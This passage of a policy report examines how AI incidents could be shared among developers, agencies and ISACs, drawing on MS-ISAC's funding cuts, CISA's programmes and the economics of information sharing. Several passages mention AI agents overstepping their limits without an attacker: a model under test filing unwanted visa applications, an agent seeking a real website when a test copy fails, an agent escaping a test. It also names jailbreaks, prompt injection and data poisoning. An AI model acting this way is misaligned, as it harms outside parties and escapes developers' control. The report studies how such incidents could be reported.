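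Federal funding ended in two stages. On 6 March 2025 the government stopped paying for ten categories of work, including threat analysis and incident response, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. CIS then paid for them itself, at more than $1 million a month, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Federal money for other services, such as network sensors, stopped on 30 September. CISA said it was moving to a "new model" of grants, free tools and advisers for local governments, as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports. Groups representing mayors, counties, cities and sheriffs had unsuccessfully asked Congress to restore the money. Less than a year later, CISA dropped the six free assessments.

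MS-ISAC now charges fees that rise with a member's operating budget. Eight months after the cut, its membership had fallen about 70%, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CIS had been covering a million dollars a month, or about $54 per member, though this leaves out the services that federal money was still supporting. Many members could not find the money partway through a budget year, and some did not think it worthwhile. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not an effective return on investment. Washington State left because of its deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Just over half of the remaining members are local organisations whose state pays for them, so one state's decision can add or remove hundreds of members at a time.

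The centre still collects data from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both down only slightly since the cut. John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security (CIS), told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre's intelligence was as good as before. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* says that staff cuts hurt the work at first but that automation has since made up for them. CIS sells memberships, so it has an interest in saying this, but the small drop in sensors does suggest that the departing members had supplied little of the data. MS-ISAC can therefore still detect attacks almost as well as before, but it warns far fewer people.

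Those who do not pay get warnings later. CIS usually posts security advisories on its website within 72 hours of e-mailing them to members, and public versions of finished analysis follow about two weeks after the members' versions. In the hospital charts example, the private notice mattered because it arrived before the fix, and a hospital that heard three days later would have missed that protection.

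CIS has tried to soften this. Governments with budgets under $25 million can apply for a free first year, and in February 2026 an official promised a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, with details still unsettled, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). When Cybersecurity Dive counted, only 254 of the 1,592 smallest members were receiving free or discounted membership.

An ISAC for AI developers would probably have the opposite problem, with a few members who could easily afford the dues. If five companies paid equal shares, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. Many of the people and organisations affected by its members' agents would also be outside the ISAC, as the State Department was in the visa case. Either the developers or a government would have to pay to warn them.

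In-kind help can create a similar dependence. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that CIS began a pilot in September 2026 in which local governments use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities. This arrangement seems sensible for a cyber centre but would be awkward for an AI warning centre, which might have to warn its users about OpenAI.

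### Scoring the hosts

Who funds a centre turned out to matter as much as who runs it. CISA paid for the CVE catalogue and MS-ISAC as well as its own staff, so one department's budget decisions affected all three within a few months. A new centre would be safer with two or more funders whose budgets do not fall at the same time, whoever runs it.

The scores below, out of five, are rough judgements from the record above. CERT/CC's score on budget cuts is based on the CVE episode, because CERT/CC and the CVE programme have a similar relationship with the government. Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because independence matters more than legal power for a centre that depends on voluntary reports, and legal power matters more for one that collects compulsory reports. A centre like the NCSC would probably score a point higher than CISA on technical depth.

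| | Research centre under contract (CERT/CC) | Government agency (CISA) | Member-owned body (ISAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 3: at a distance from politics, but a sponsor can end the contract | 1: the president can fire the director, and did in 2020 | 4: answers to its members, though it may hesitate to embarrass them |
| Technical depth | 4: can keep specialists for years and see sensitive data | 3: sees across many industries, but about a third of its staff left | 3: knows its members' systems well; MS-ISAC kept most of its data but cut staff |
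| Reach | 4: anyone can report, and its warnings can be public | 3: covers every critical sector, but has lost staff who work with companies | 2: paying members come first; MS-ISAC lost about 70% of its members |
| Legal power | 1: can only ask | 3: can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but to few private companies | 1: can expel a member |
| Survival of a budget cut | 2: one contract can end everything at once, as CVE users nearly found | 3: kept working with two-thirds of its staff, but rehiring is slow | 3: MS-ISAC survived on fees, with 30% of its members; a centre that already lives on dues is safer |

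## Choosing between a new AI centre and existing ones

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration chose the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to lead the AI-ISAC before deciding what kind of body it would be. DHS was to set it up with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As of the end of November 2026, the government does not appear to have launched it. By then one existing ISAC had argued against creating it, the largest AI developers had agreed among themselves to share information, and the White House had opened a clearinghouse with a different purpose.

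### What the Action Plan asks for

According to the plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC is supposed to help critical infrastructure sectors share "AI-security threat information and intelligence". It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to use it to exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to attacks that criminals can make with AI, such as sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware, and to vulnerabilities in AI models themselves.

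That wording does not mention an agent that breaks its limits without an attacker. In computer security a "threat" usually has somebody behind it, so the AI-ISAC would cover stolen model weights and prompt injections, but probably not the visa applications. It is less clear whether it would cover misuse. The criminal who has a chatbot write scam e-mails is a threat, but his victims are mostly private individuals, and the plan describes a service for infrastructure operators. The examples of malicious activity that CyberScoop quotes from the plan are also attacks on AI systems. One is data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.

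The plan treats loss of control as a research problem. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, states that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The administration responded with a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, although some passages seem to address it under other names. The administration disliked the phrase, so the gap in the AI-ISAC's remit may be partly political.

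The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* covers incident response under a separate heading, and that part led to the October 2026 practices, which ask developers to report control incidents to CAISI and the NSA. If the government carries out both parts of the plan as written, a developer will report attacks to the AI-ISAC and uninstructed behaviour to CAISI, even though it may not know at first which of the two it is seeing.

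### A memo and a rival with the same name

On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was going through the agencies. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he had several options to consider and knew of no launch date. He said the most important part was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. Officials did not want to duplicate the work of private groups, and they worried that a poor design would later make the industry feel the need to build a parallel group.

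Another group was already using the name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), an October press release, announces a centre in Florida under the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private body for information-sharing organisations. The centre calls itself a "globally trusted platform" and says it monitors threats from the seabed to space around the clock, but the release names no members. Two former DHS officials were to speak at the launch. Andersen was still discussing the government's version as a draft more than three months later, so the two are separate projects. A company told to "report it to the AI-ISAC" could easily send its logs to the wrong one.

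In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the government's centre as something the plan called for. Since then the administration has worked on AI threats through other bodies. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story relayed by EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That is very close to the AI-ISAC's job. The Super Intelligence Force's report, due around the start of February 2027, would be an obvious place to say whether the memo is still active.

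### What CISA's exercises tested

CISA had begun preparing for AI incidents before the Action Plan. On 13 June 2024, it held its first exercise for AI experts, a tabletop exercise in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) describes a simulated cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments.

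CISA used what it learned to draft a playbook, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. It published the final version on 14 January 2025. According to CISA (2025), the playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. Any AI-ISAC would need a similar document, so CISA has already done part of the work.

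It is harder to say what the exercises proved. The networking company Cisco, which took part, calls the resulting playbook practical in *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*. But a tabletop exercise cannot show whether a company's lawyers would let it share any information during a real incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the exercises aimed to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", but the objectives it lists are about cyber incidents and leave out an AI agent that misbehaves without being hacked.

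In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running it and wanted more such exercises. He complained that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve, because there are many kinds of information and many pairs of sharer and recipient. He suggested asking instead what each party lacks and would gain from the others.

A good way to compare the options for AI is by whose needs each would meet. A power company needs to know how attackers are using AI against companies like it. A developer needs to know how other developers' models have failed, so it can check its own. The owner of a website that an agent has misused may not know that anything happened. The government cannot see the developers' logs, which hold most of the evidence. No one body is well placed to meet all these needs.

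### Using the ISACs that already exist

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's ISAC, thinks a new centre is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built an ISAC for others such as phishing or custom malware. In its view, an ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which matter most, which a centre covering only AI could not do. The IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and the ISACs exchange findings through their national council. The IT-ISAC adds that the government can already share any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

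The IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, since a new centre would compete with it for attention and possibly for members, but recent events support that answer. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use language models to automate stages of a hack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents across federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, though it did not give a number. According to CISA, the tools make attacks faster and let attackers try more organisations at once, but do not change the attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target.

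CISA gave the familiar advice to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first, and keep logs where an intruder cannot alter them. It issued the warning as an ordinary alert, without an AI-ISAC. A hospital will get more from this advice if it comes through the health ISAC, whose staff know which machines a ward cannot switch off for patching. For attacks made with AI, the IT-ISAC seems to be right.

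The IT-ISAC's argument does not extend to failures of AI, because its post is about "threat actors" throughout and the visa case had none. An existing ISAC would probably have heard of the forms only if Anthropic had chosen to tell it.

### A new centre backed by the government

A new centre would be most useful for reaching developers, who can see things that no single industry can. CNAS gives the example of an attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring, in which the AI did most of the work and the human role was only "strategic". Suppose a bank and a water company each notice a strange login and report it to their own sector's ISAC. The company that runs the model may be able to see that the same customer account is behind both, but it belongs to neither ISAC and has no routine way to tell them. With an AI-ISAC, it could make one report, and the centre would pass the warning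 to every sector affected.

There also seems to be demand. In a World Economic Forum survey that CNAS cites, 87% of executives named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of the past year, although this measures concern rather than the number of attacks.

The government could contribute intelligence about attackers, and it has people who understand the models. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, CAISI has assembled scientists with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity, who work with OpenAI and Anthropic on security risks. Most ISACs would struggle to hire such a team.

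The main argument against a government-run centre is the record of earlier ones. *Defending Cyberspace* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that government-managed clearinghouses do not deliver information that is timely or specific enough to act on. Its evidence includes the "chronic underperformance" of AIS, CISA's automated system for exchanging threat indicators. The project also suspects the government of using cybersecurity to extend its control over advanced AI. The complaint about AIS does not depend on that suspicion and is harder to dismiss, because an AI-ISAC under DHS, CISA's parent department, could also underperform. CISA also stopped funding MS-ISAC in 2025, so a developer would want to know who would fund the new centre after its first two years.

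### A developers' club

AI developers have already started sharing information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

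The forum's main advantage is that its members can act on what they hear. If one developer learns that its model goes looking for the real website when a practice copy fails to load, the others can search their own transcripts for the same behaviour within days. Their engineers can also discuss jailbreak details that nobody should publish. Only a handful of companies are involved, so the people sharing information can know one another, as the people who responded to the 1988 worm did.

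It has the same limits as the 1988 response. Neither the State Department nor a small company that builds a product on a downloaded open model is a member. Members decide what leaves the group, and they have obvious reasons to keep embarrassing events within it. It is also unclear whether the agreement's three categories cover control incidents. When an agent files unwanted forms, nobody has attacked it, and filling in forms is hardly a dangerous capability. Members could call the behaviour a vulnerability if they chose to.

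### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the proposed sector would range from chips and data centres to model weights. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many industries now depend on a few models that one attack could spread through several sectors at once. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross between them.

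Designation as critical infrastructure gives an industry access to government help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. It would probably lead to an ISAC, since the federal government asked each earlier sector to form one. This route has some appeal because the industry would design the centre itself and would not have to wait for officials to finish a memo.

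Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects the government to eventually cover advanced models, either as a new sector or within an existing one such as information technology. He also predicted a fight over who would lead. Other industries, including space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status but have not been given their own sector.

Designation treats AI companies as potential victims whose loss would seriously harm the country. This makes sense for data centres, which drones have already attacked abroad, and for the theft of model weights. It does little for people affected by a control incident, unless the government makes it a condition that the sector's ISAC also warn outsiders. Much of the promised help would come from CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff and cut some of its free services.

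### What Gold Eagle does

The US government has a new AI clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which people sometimes assume is a warning centre for AI. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The White House announced it on 14 July, and the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together. According to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), CISA's first steps under the order included giving federal agencies access to AI tools for defending their systems.

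Gold Eagle exists because AI models have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. If ten companies use the same model to scan a popular piece of free software, all ten may find the same bug. The volunteers who maintain the software then receive ten reports, some of them possibly wrong, and have to sort through them in their spare time. Gold Eagle is meant to check that reported flaws are real, remove duplicates, and keep companies from scanning for the same things. A senior official told Hadas Gold, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that engineers from industry and government would then decide which flaws to fix first and fix them. The White House would not name the companies involved.

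Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. A legal briefing on Mondaq says that Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to software makers through the disclosure platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute, and that participants may have to rely on the 2015 sharing law for legal protection. That law expires on 11 December 2026, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. CISA tells companies to keep using the disclosure platform directly for traditional vulnerability reports and to report active incidents through existing channels.

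Gold Eagle therefore uses AI to inspect other systems. When a model finds that anyone on a hospital's wi-fi can open patient charts, the clearinghouse can confirm the fault, and the manufacturer can fix it. If a model files false visa applications, however, there is no faulty line of code to confirm or patch. Some events would involve both kinds of problem. If an agent escaped from a test through a flaw in ordinary software, Gold Eagle could get the flaw fixed, but someone else would have to deal with the agent.

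### Filling the gap

The table shows where the five events described earlier could be reported today. Its entries are judgements based on each channel's purpose, because several channels have little or no public record of handling such cases.

| Event | Best channel available now | Who might not hear |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model | CISA or the IT-ISAC | Few people, if the developer reports it |
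| A jailbreak | The Frontier Model Forum | Developers outside the forum, and companies whose products use the model |
| A prompt injection | The victim's own ISAC, or CISA | Users of similar agents in other industries |
| A criminal's scam e-mails | The police, if a victim complains | The developer, and most other targets |
| A model under test files visa applications | CAISI and the NSA | Owners of other websites that agents might misuse |

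Existing bodies can handle most attacks, so a new centre that duplicated them would waste money and annoy the people whose help it needed. Coverage is weakest for misuse and control incidents, which the plan's wording for the AI-ISAC is also least likely to cover. If the government does finish its memo, it would do better to name them explicitly.

An AI warning centre could also start smaller. Developers already have instructions to report control incidents to CAISI, which has the right scientists. CERT/CC opened with four part-time staff, and handling the publicly recorded agent cases, about four a month, would not require many more. CAISI lacks a way to reach the public and the owners of affected systems, but CISA and the ISACs have the contacts to distribute its warnings.

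CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 after hearing about a jailbreak. Developers might reasonably hesitate to send their worst logs to a department that can do that. They would more readily trust an independent research centre under contract, modelled on CERT/CC, but it would take longer to set up and need more than one source of funding. In the meantime, CAISI could collect the reports if the government promised in writing not to use them as grounds for restricting a model.

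## Getting competing firms to share voluntarily

A written promise from the government would remove one reason for a developer to keep an incident to itself, but the company would still have to consider its customers, lawyers and rivals. Banks and software makers have faced the same choice about whether to share since the first ISACs opened, and economists have tried to explain why many join a sharing centre and then share very little.

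### Why firms keep quiet

If a bank tells a sharing centre that a thief has copied customer records, word may get out and customers may move their money. The victims' lawyers may demand a copy of the report, a regulator may open an inquiry, and competitors may use the news to win business. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of Egghead.com, an online shop that was hacked in 2000 and went bankrupt partly because of the backlash from its customers. Firms also worry that documents they give to a government agency could be released under freedom-of-information law, although statutes now protect some of what they share.

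The centre itself may leak the information that firms share with it. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, claiming that the centre had passed the firm's vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case that Gal-Or and Ghose describe, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

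Even a firm with nothing to fear from reporting may not bother. Warnings usually go to every member, including those that never report, so a firm can free-ride on the others' reports. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

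### A two-firm example

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. When a firm shares, some fraction of its spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version, if firm A shares half its security work, every $2 A spends protects firm B as much as $1 of B's own spending. The model leaves out any benefit a firm might get from a rival's misfortune, and including that benefit would make sharing even harder.

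The following numbers are adapted from an example in the paper. A breach costs either firm $432,000. If a firm has x thousand dollars' worth of protection, its chance of a breach is 0.5/(1 + x/2)². A firm on its own does best by spending $10,000, which cuts the chance to 1 in 72. Its expected loss is then $6,000, which brings its total expected cost to $16,000.

If both firms share half their work, each still wants $10,000 worth of protection, but it spends only $6,667 and gets the other $3,333 worth from the other firm's shared work. Both are as safe as before, and each firm's total cost falls from $16,000 to $12,667.

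Suppose A shares and B does not. A gets nothing from B, so it still spends $10,000. B gets $5,000 worth of protection free, spends another $5,000 and pays $11,000 in all. B saves money by not sharing, because the table adds $1,000 to the cost of any firm that shares, to cover its lawyers' time and the risk of a leak.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A pays $13,667, B pays $13,667 | A pays $17,000, B pays $11,000 |
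| A withholds | A pays $11,000, B pays $17,000 | A pays $16,000, B pays $16,000 |

Each firm is better off withholding whatever the other does, so both withhold and pay $16,000, though they could have paid $13,667. In their general model, Gordon and colleagues also conclude that firms share nothing if they can choose how much to share and nothing rewards them for it. Making reports easier to file reduces the incentive to withhold but does not remove it. Even if the $1,000 cost of filing fell to zero, a firm whose partner shared would still save $1,667 by withholding.

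One proposal is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it back a fixed sum equal to their expected losses if everyone shared fully. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own. But in the example A would owe $432,000 whenever B had a breach, and A's board would probably not agree to that. The centre would also need to know every member's risks and losses. Gentler options include fees that vary between members and subsidised insurance.

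In the model, sharing always lowers the members' total costs, but it does not always make them safer, because they may cut their own security spending too much. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The members accept this because they save more than they expect to lose. People outside the group might not accept it, and the model does not count their losses. An AI developer's calculation would similarly leave out most of the loss to a website owner whose forms its agent had filled in.

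### When sharing pays

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by including how customers react. In their model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if its secrets leak. But customers also trust a firm more, and buy more from it, when its rival shares security information with it. If this second effect is strong enough, both firms share, and when one shares more, so does the other.

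In this model, close competitors gain the most from sharing, because extra demand lets them avoid some of the price-cutting that would otherwise reduce their profits. Larger firms also gain more than smaller ones. If one firm commits first, both share more than they would if they chose at the same time.

Voluntary sharing depends mainly on whether customers notice it and approve. If sharing by one firm lowered demand for the other's products, neither firm would share. The incentive also weakens when security costs grow with sales, because sharing then lowers the rival's costs and lets it cut prices. The paper's example of the benefit is security companies that sell to large corporations, whose buyers may well ask about information sharing. It seems less likely that many people choose a bank based on its ISAC membership.

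Both papers are theoretical, and they agree that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for everyone. Both call for proper data on what the sharing organisations do.

### What the banks' centre does

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, is the usual example of successful voluntary sharing. It was founded in 1999 and grew from a few dozen members, mostly large firms, in the early 2000s to several thousand about a decade later. This growth shows that firms value what they receive, but it is weaker evidence about how much they send in.

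FS-ISAC verifies firms' identities before admitting them. This keeps out thieves and journalists, and it means that members have similar systems and face similar attackers. But vetting a firm doesn't show whether its staff will keep shared information confidential. Security staff could know one another when there were a few dozen members, but nobody knows the staff of several thousand firms, any of whom might forward an e-mail.

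The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) deals with forwarding. The sender puts a label on each message to say how far it may travel. FIRST, the forum of response teams, maintains the current version, which has these labels:

- TLP:RED is for the named recipients, or the people in the room, and nobody else.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's own organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients.
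- TLP:GREEN is for the wider community, such as other banks, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a bank might label the name of the branch a thief got into RED and the internet address he used GREEN. The protocol is useful because even a tired analyst can understand it. But a label has no legal force of its own, and cautious senders tend to choose one that is too strict. If the bank also labels the address RED, recipients cannot pass it to the colleagues who would block it.

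Members can also send reports to FS-ISAC anonymously. This removes much of the risk to a firm's reputation, at least in a large group where hundreds of banks could have had the same problem. But other members then cannot ask the sender what happened next or judge how well it understood the problem. An unusual detail, such as the name of a rare payment system, may also reveal the sender.

A non-disclosure agreement goes further than a label, because a member that leaks has broken a contract. It is reasonable to ask members to sign one, if only to reassure their lawyers, but enforcing it is harder. When hundreds of people have read a message, the victim may never find out who passed it on, and a lawsuit would publicise what the victim wanted to hide. A court order to disclose may also override the agreement. Next Generation Software Services responded to its grievance against CERT by leaving.

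Vetting, labels, anonymity and contracts all make sharing less dangerous, but they do little about free-riding, because a firm that stays silent gets the same warnings as one that reports. Analysts can reduce free-riding by sending useful information back to the firm that reported. For example, a bank might forward a suspicious invoice and hear from an analyst within an hour that six other banks have had the same one and that the thieves usually try the payroll system next. Only the bank that reported gets this answer in time to use it. In the two-firm example, a reply worth more than $2,667 to the firm that reported would make sharing the better choice whatever the other firm did. Writing such replies requires analysts with enough time and knowledge, and they are expensive to employ.

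FS-ISAC also divides its members into smaller groups, such as one for payment processors and another for clearing houses and exchanges. Members talk more freely in them because they know who is listening. In 2016 eight of the largest American banks set up their own centre under FS-ISAC for threats to the whole financial system. It later became a separate body and admitted energy companies. Small groups restore some of the trust that existed in 1988, but a community bank that belongs to none of them relies on someone else to pass warnings on.

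Members of FS-ISAC had an unusually strong reason to cooperate in late 2012, when attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic, one bank after another. A bank that had already been attacked could describe the traffic to the next target, and it lost little by doing so because its customers could see that its website was down. Sharing is harder with most control incidents, because they stay in the developer's logs until the developer chooses to disclose them.

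### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS), which began in March 2016, lets computers exchange threat indicators directly. It is free, voluntary and open to companies, agencies, ISACs and foreign governments that sign an agreement. CISA's analysts remove personal information unrelated to the threat, and CISA does not give a company's name to other agencies unless the company consents.

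The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited the programme every two years. The table comes from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 volume, which comes from an earlier audit.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | nearly 180,000 |
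| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The reported volumes may be unreliable. The 2017 and 2018 totals count an indicator twice if CISA sent it to both companies and federal agencies. Companies received about 332,000 indicators in 2017 and 408,000 in 2018, far fewer than the totals suggest. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace the 2019 and 2020 figures to any source. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and they produced two conflicting diagrams of which way the data flowed.

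Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, but the swings in volume came mostly from a few large contributors. One federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* attributes this to security concerns. The apparent recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, with more than 4 million indicators in each. Without it, the year's total would have been around 1.5 million, not much more than in 2023.

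DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 AIS participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018. Some of this was surely the free-riding that the economists predicted, but the audits also found other obstacles. Small companies and agencies could describe an incident in an e-mail but lacked the staff or software to convert it to the format AIS required. Some agencies did not want their information to reach foreign participants.

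Participants that did take the data often found it of little use. For the 2020 report, auditors asked 17 participants about the data, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. An internet address with no explanation might belong to a criminal or to a company that once hosted one. Some indicators turned out to be harmless, and blocking them could cut off legitimate traffic.

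In 2017 and 2018 nobody at CISA worked on AIS full time. Its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. In August 2021 CISA lost two contractors who supported the programme because their funding ran out. One federal agency complained that CISA was slow to confirm whether the agency's indicators were adequate, and agencies that hear nothing back have little reason to share again.

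GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by Congress's audit office, is more favourable. It concludes that the 2015 sharing law and the policies under it have "positively contributed" to sharing, and notes that outside organisations previously had no readily available way to share threat information. The reviews are compatible, because GAO mostly described whether agencies had done what the law required, and a programme can do that and still be disappointing. The inspector general agrees that CISA met the law's requirements.

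Some evidence suggests that AIS helps those who stay. The private participants interviewed by auditors for the 2025 report called it useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached replied, and people who have given up on a service rarely answer questions about it. ISACs and commercial products also pass on AIS data, so it reaches more organisations than the table shows. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

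AIS offered firms a free service, some legal protection and a way to keep their names from other agencies, yet very few contributed. Fear of exposure therefore cannot be the only reason firms stay quiet. A centre for AI incidents would do better to spend $1 million a month on staff who can accept reports by plain e-mail, ask sensible questions about them and reply.

### Half a dozen rivals

About half a dozen companies build the most advanced AI models. A centre for them would be far smaller than FS-ISAC, and some of the methods banks use would not work there.

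Anonymity would be the first thing lost in a group of six. Each member would know that an unsigned report came from one of the other five, so a random guess would be right a fifth of the time, and the details would usually identify the sender. If the report described the visa forms, the others would only need to remember who had been testing models on government paperwork. The centre could wait until two developers had reported the same failure and describe the reports together, but the remaining four would have no warning in the meantime. It would be more honest to assume that members will know who sent what, and use RED to keep the name inside the group.

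However, six companies can meet in one room, and the Frontier Model Forum already allows them to. The two-firm example covers only one decision, whereas these companies would face the same decision every few months. If A withholds once while B shares, A saves $2,667. If B then stops sharing too, A pays $16,000 instead of $13,667 each time after that, and by the second time it has lost more than it saved. Companies that expect to keep dealing with one another therefore have a good reason to share, even without a fine or a subsidy.

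Reciprocal sharing only works if members notice when one of them withholds reports. This is difficult because a developer that reports nothing may be hiding something or may have had a quiet quarter. Instead of waiting for reports, the centre could describe a failure that one member had found, then ask every member to search its own logs for the same behaviour and reply with the number of cases, even if it was zero. A missing reply would then be noticeable. A developer could still lie, but lying in writing to people who might later learn the truth is riskier than keeping quiet.

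Gal-Or and Ghose's results seem partly encouraging for AI, because AI companies are large and their products are close substitutes. Customers may also judge these companies as a group, so that one firm's accident frightens another's buyers. A developer would then protect its own sales by helping a rival avoid an accident. But sharing can also make the rival more competitive. A training method that stops an agent from wandering off its task probably also makes the agent a better product, and no company wants to give that away.

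Developers could avoid much of this problem by reporting failures without disclosing how they fixed them. A rival reading a plain account of what an agent did would learn what to check for but very little about how to build a better model. Developers would find it harder to share failures they could explain only by describing their training methods, so the centre should expect fewer reports of these.

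Gal-Or and Ghose warn that firms meeting to coordinate security might also coordinate prices, which could leave the public worse off. To guard against this, a developers' group would need a written agenda and someone present who does not work for a developer. That person could also prepare a GREEN version of each warning for the existing ISACs, whose members run the websites and systems that the agents are likely to reach.

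## Protecting firms that share from legal risk

An outsider in the room may stop developers from discussing prices, but their lawyers will still ask whether a shared report could end up in a lawsuit. American law partly addresses this concern for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private organisations share certain information with one another or the government for a cybersecurity purpose, despite other laws that might forbid it. It also limits what courts, regulators and the public can do with the information.

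### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify hostile scanning of a network, a way of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, a trick that gets an employee to let an attacker in, the channel an attacker uses to direct infected machines, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a threat. A defensive measure is something that counters a threat, such as a rule that blocks an address. The word "necessary" keeps the category of indicators fairly narrow, so a firm can share a malicious e-mail but not the rest of the inbox.

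**Personal data.** Before sharing an indicator, a firm must remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows identifies a particular person. It can do this by hand or with software. A bank passing on a fake invoice would keep the thief's address and delete the customer's account number. The rule covers only what the firm knows at the time, so an honest oversight does not break it.

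Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private organisation for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator in a way the law allows. This protects a bank that tells other banks how a thief got in, but its customers can still sue it over the poor security that let the thief in.

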